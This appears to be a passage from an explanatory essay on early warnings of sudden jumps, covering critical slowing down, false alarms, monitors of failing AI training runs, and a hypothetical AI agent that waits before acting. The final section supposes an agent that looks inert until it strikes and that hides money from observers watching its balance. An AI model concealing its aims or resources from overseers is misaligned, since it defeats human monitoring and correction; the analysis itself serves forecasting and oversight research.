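In theory, a system nearing a jump caused by a threshold recovers more slowly from small pushes, which is called critical slowing down. The ball in the tilting valley follows d*x*/d*t* = *r* + *x* − *x*³ and rolls into the next valley once the tilt *r* passes 0.385. After a small push, it returns to its resting place at a rate of 3*x*² − 1. That rate is 2 on level ground, 0.86 at a tilt of 0.3, and 0.19 at a tilt of 0.38. Recovery is only 2.3 times slower than on level ground when the tilt is already more than three quarters of the way to the threshold, so the warning is clearest just before the jump, when recovery is about ten times slower.

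Random jolts push the ball, so an observer doesn't need to. As recovery slows, the effects of successive jolts accumulate. As the ground goes from level to a tilt of 0.38, the variance of the ball's position rises about tenfold if the jolts stay equally strong. The correlation between its positions one unit of time apart rises from 0.14 to 0.83. So researchers who study lakes, fisheries and the climate look for rising variance and correlation in their records.

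Rising variance and rising correlation can both be false alarms. Even if the valley hasn't changed, stronger jolts raise the variance and longer-lasting jolts raise the correlation. A valley can also become shallower and then deepen again without disappearing. In a short record, chance alone can produce a rising trend, especially if the analyst tries several ways of smoothing the data.

A jump can also come with no warning. One large jolt can throw the ball over the ridge while the valley is still deep, and a fast tilt may leave too little time to measure any slowing in its recovery. Other systems may have no resting place that weakens before a jump. Neither the fuel that accumulates on Dynasys nor a coarse score that hides steady progress makes anything recover more slowly. Hyperbolic growth has no resting place either, but its shrinking doubling times give some warning.

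Warnings of training failures can be weak in practice. Zhao and colleagues compared 100 runs that failed with 200 similar runs that didn't. When the failure was 2% of the planned training away, the best language models ranked a failing run as riskier than a healthy one 73% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. When it was 10% away, language models did so only 61% to 67% of the time. With one false alarm allowed for every five healthy runs, the best monitor caught 41% of failures. This excludes a monitor that read the quantity the researchers had used to define many of the failures.

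### The agent that waits

Altair's agent that bides its time is harder to forecast than a ball or a training run, because the agent decides when the jump happens. Until then, its optimization curve may look exactly like that of a system that can't do anything.

Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that a system is such an agent, and that an agent would be equally likely to act in any of the next 200 months. The chance that it acts in the first month is 0.25%. After 100 months without action, the probability that the system is an agent has fallen to a third. But if it is one, it must act within the remaining 100 months, so the chance that it acts in the next month has risen to 0.33%. After a long flat record, the observer therefore expects a jump in the next month slightly more than at the start, despite having more doubt that the system is an agent. Under other assumptions about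 the agent's timing, the chance of a jump could have fallen, and the observer can't tell from the flat curve which assumptions are right.

An observer who knows what the agent wants can predict the direction of the jump but not its date. Knowing what the agent is waiting for would help more. If it needs a certain amount of money before it can act, its bank balance predicts the date better than its optimization curve does. This works only if the observer can see all the money, and an agent that knows someone is watching its balance has a reason to keep some of it elsewhere.
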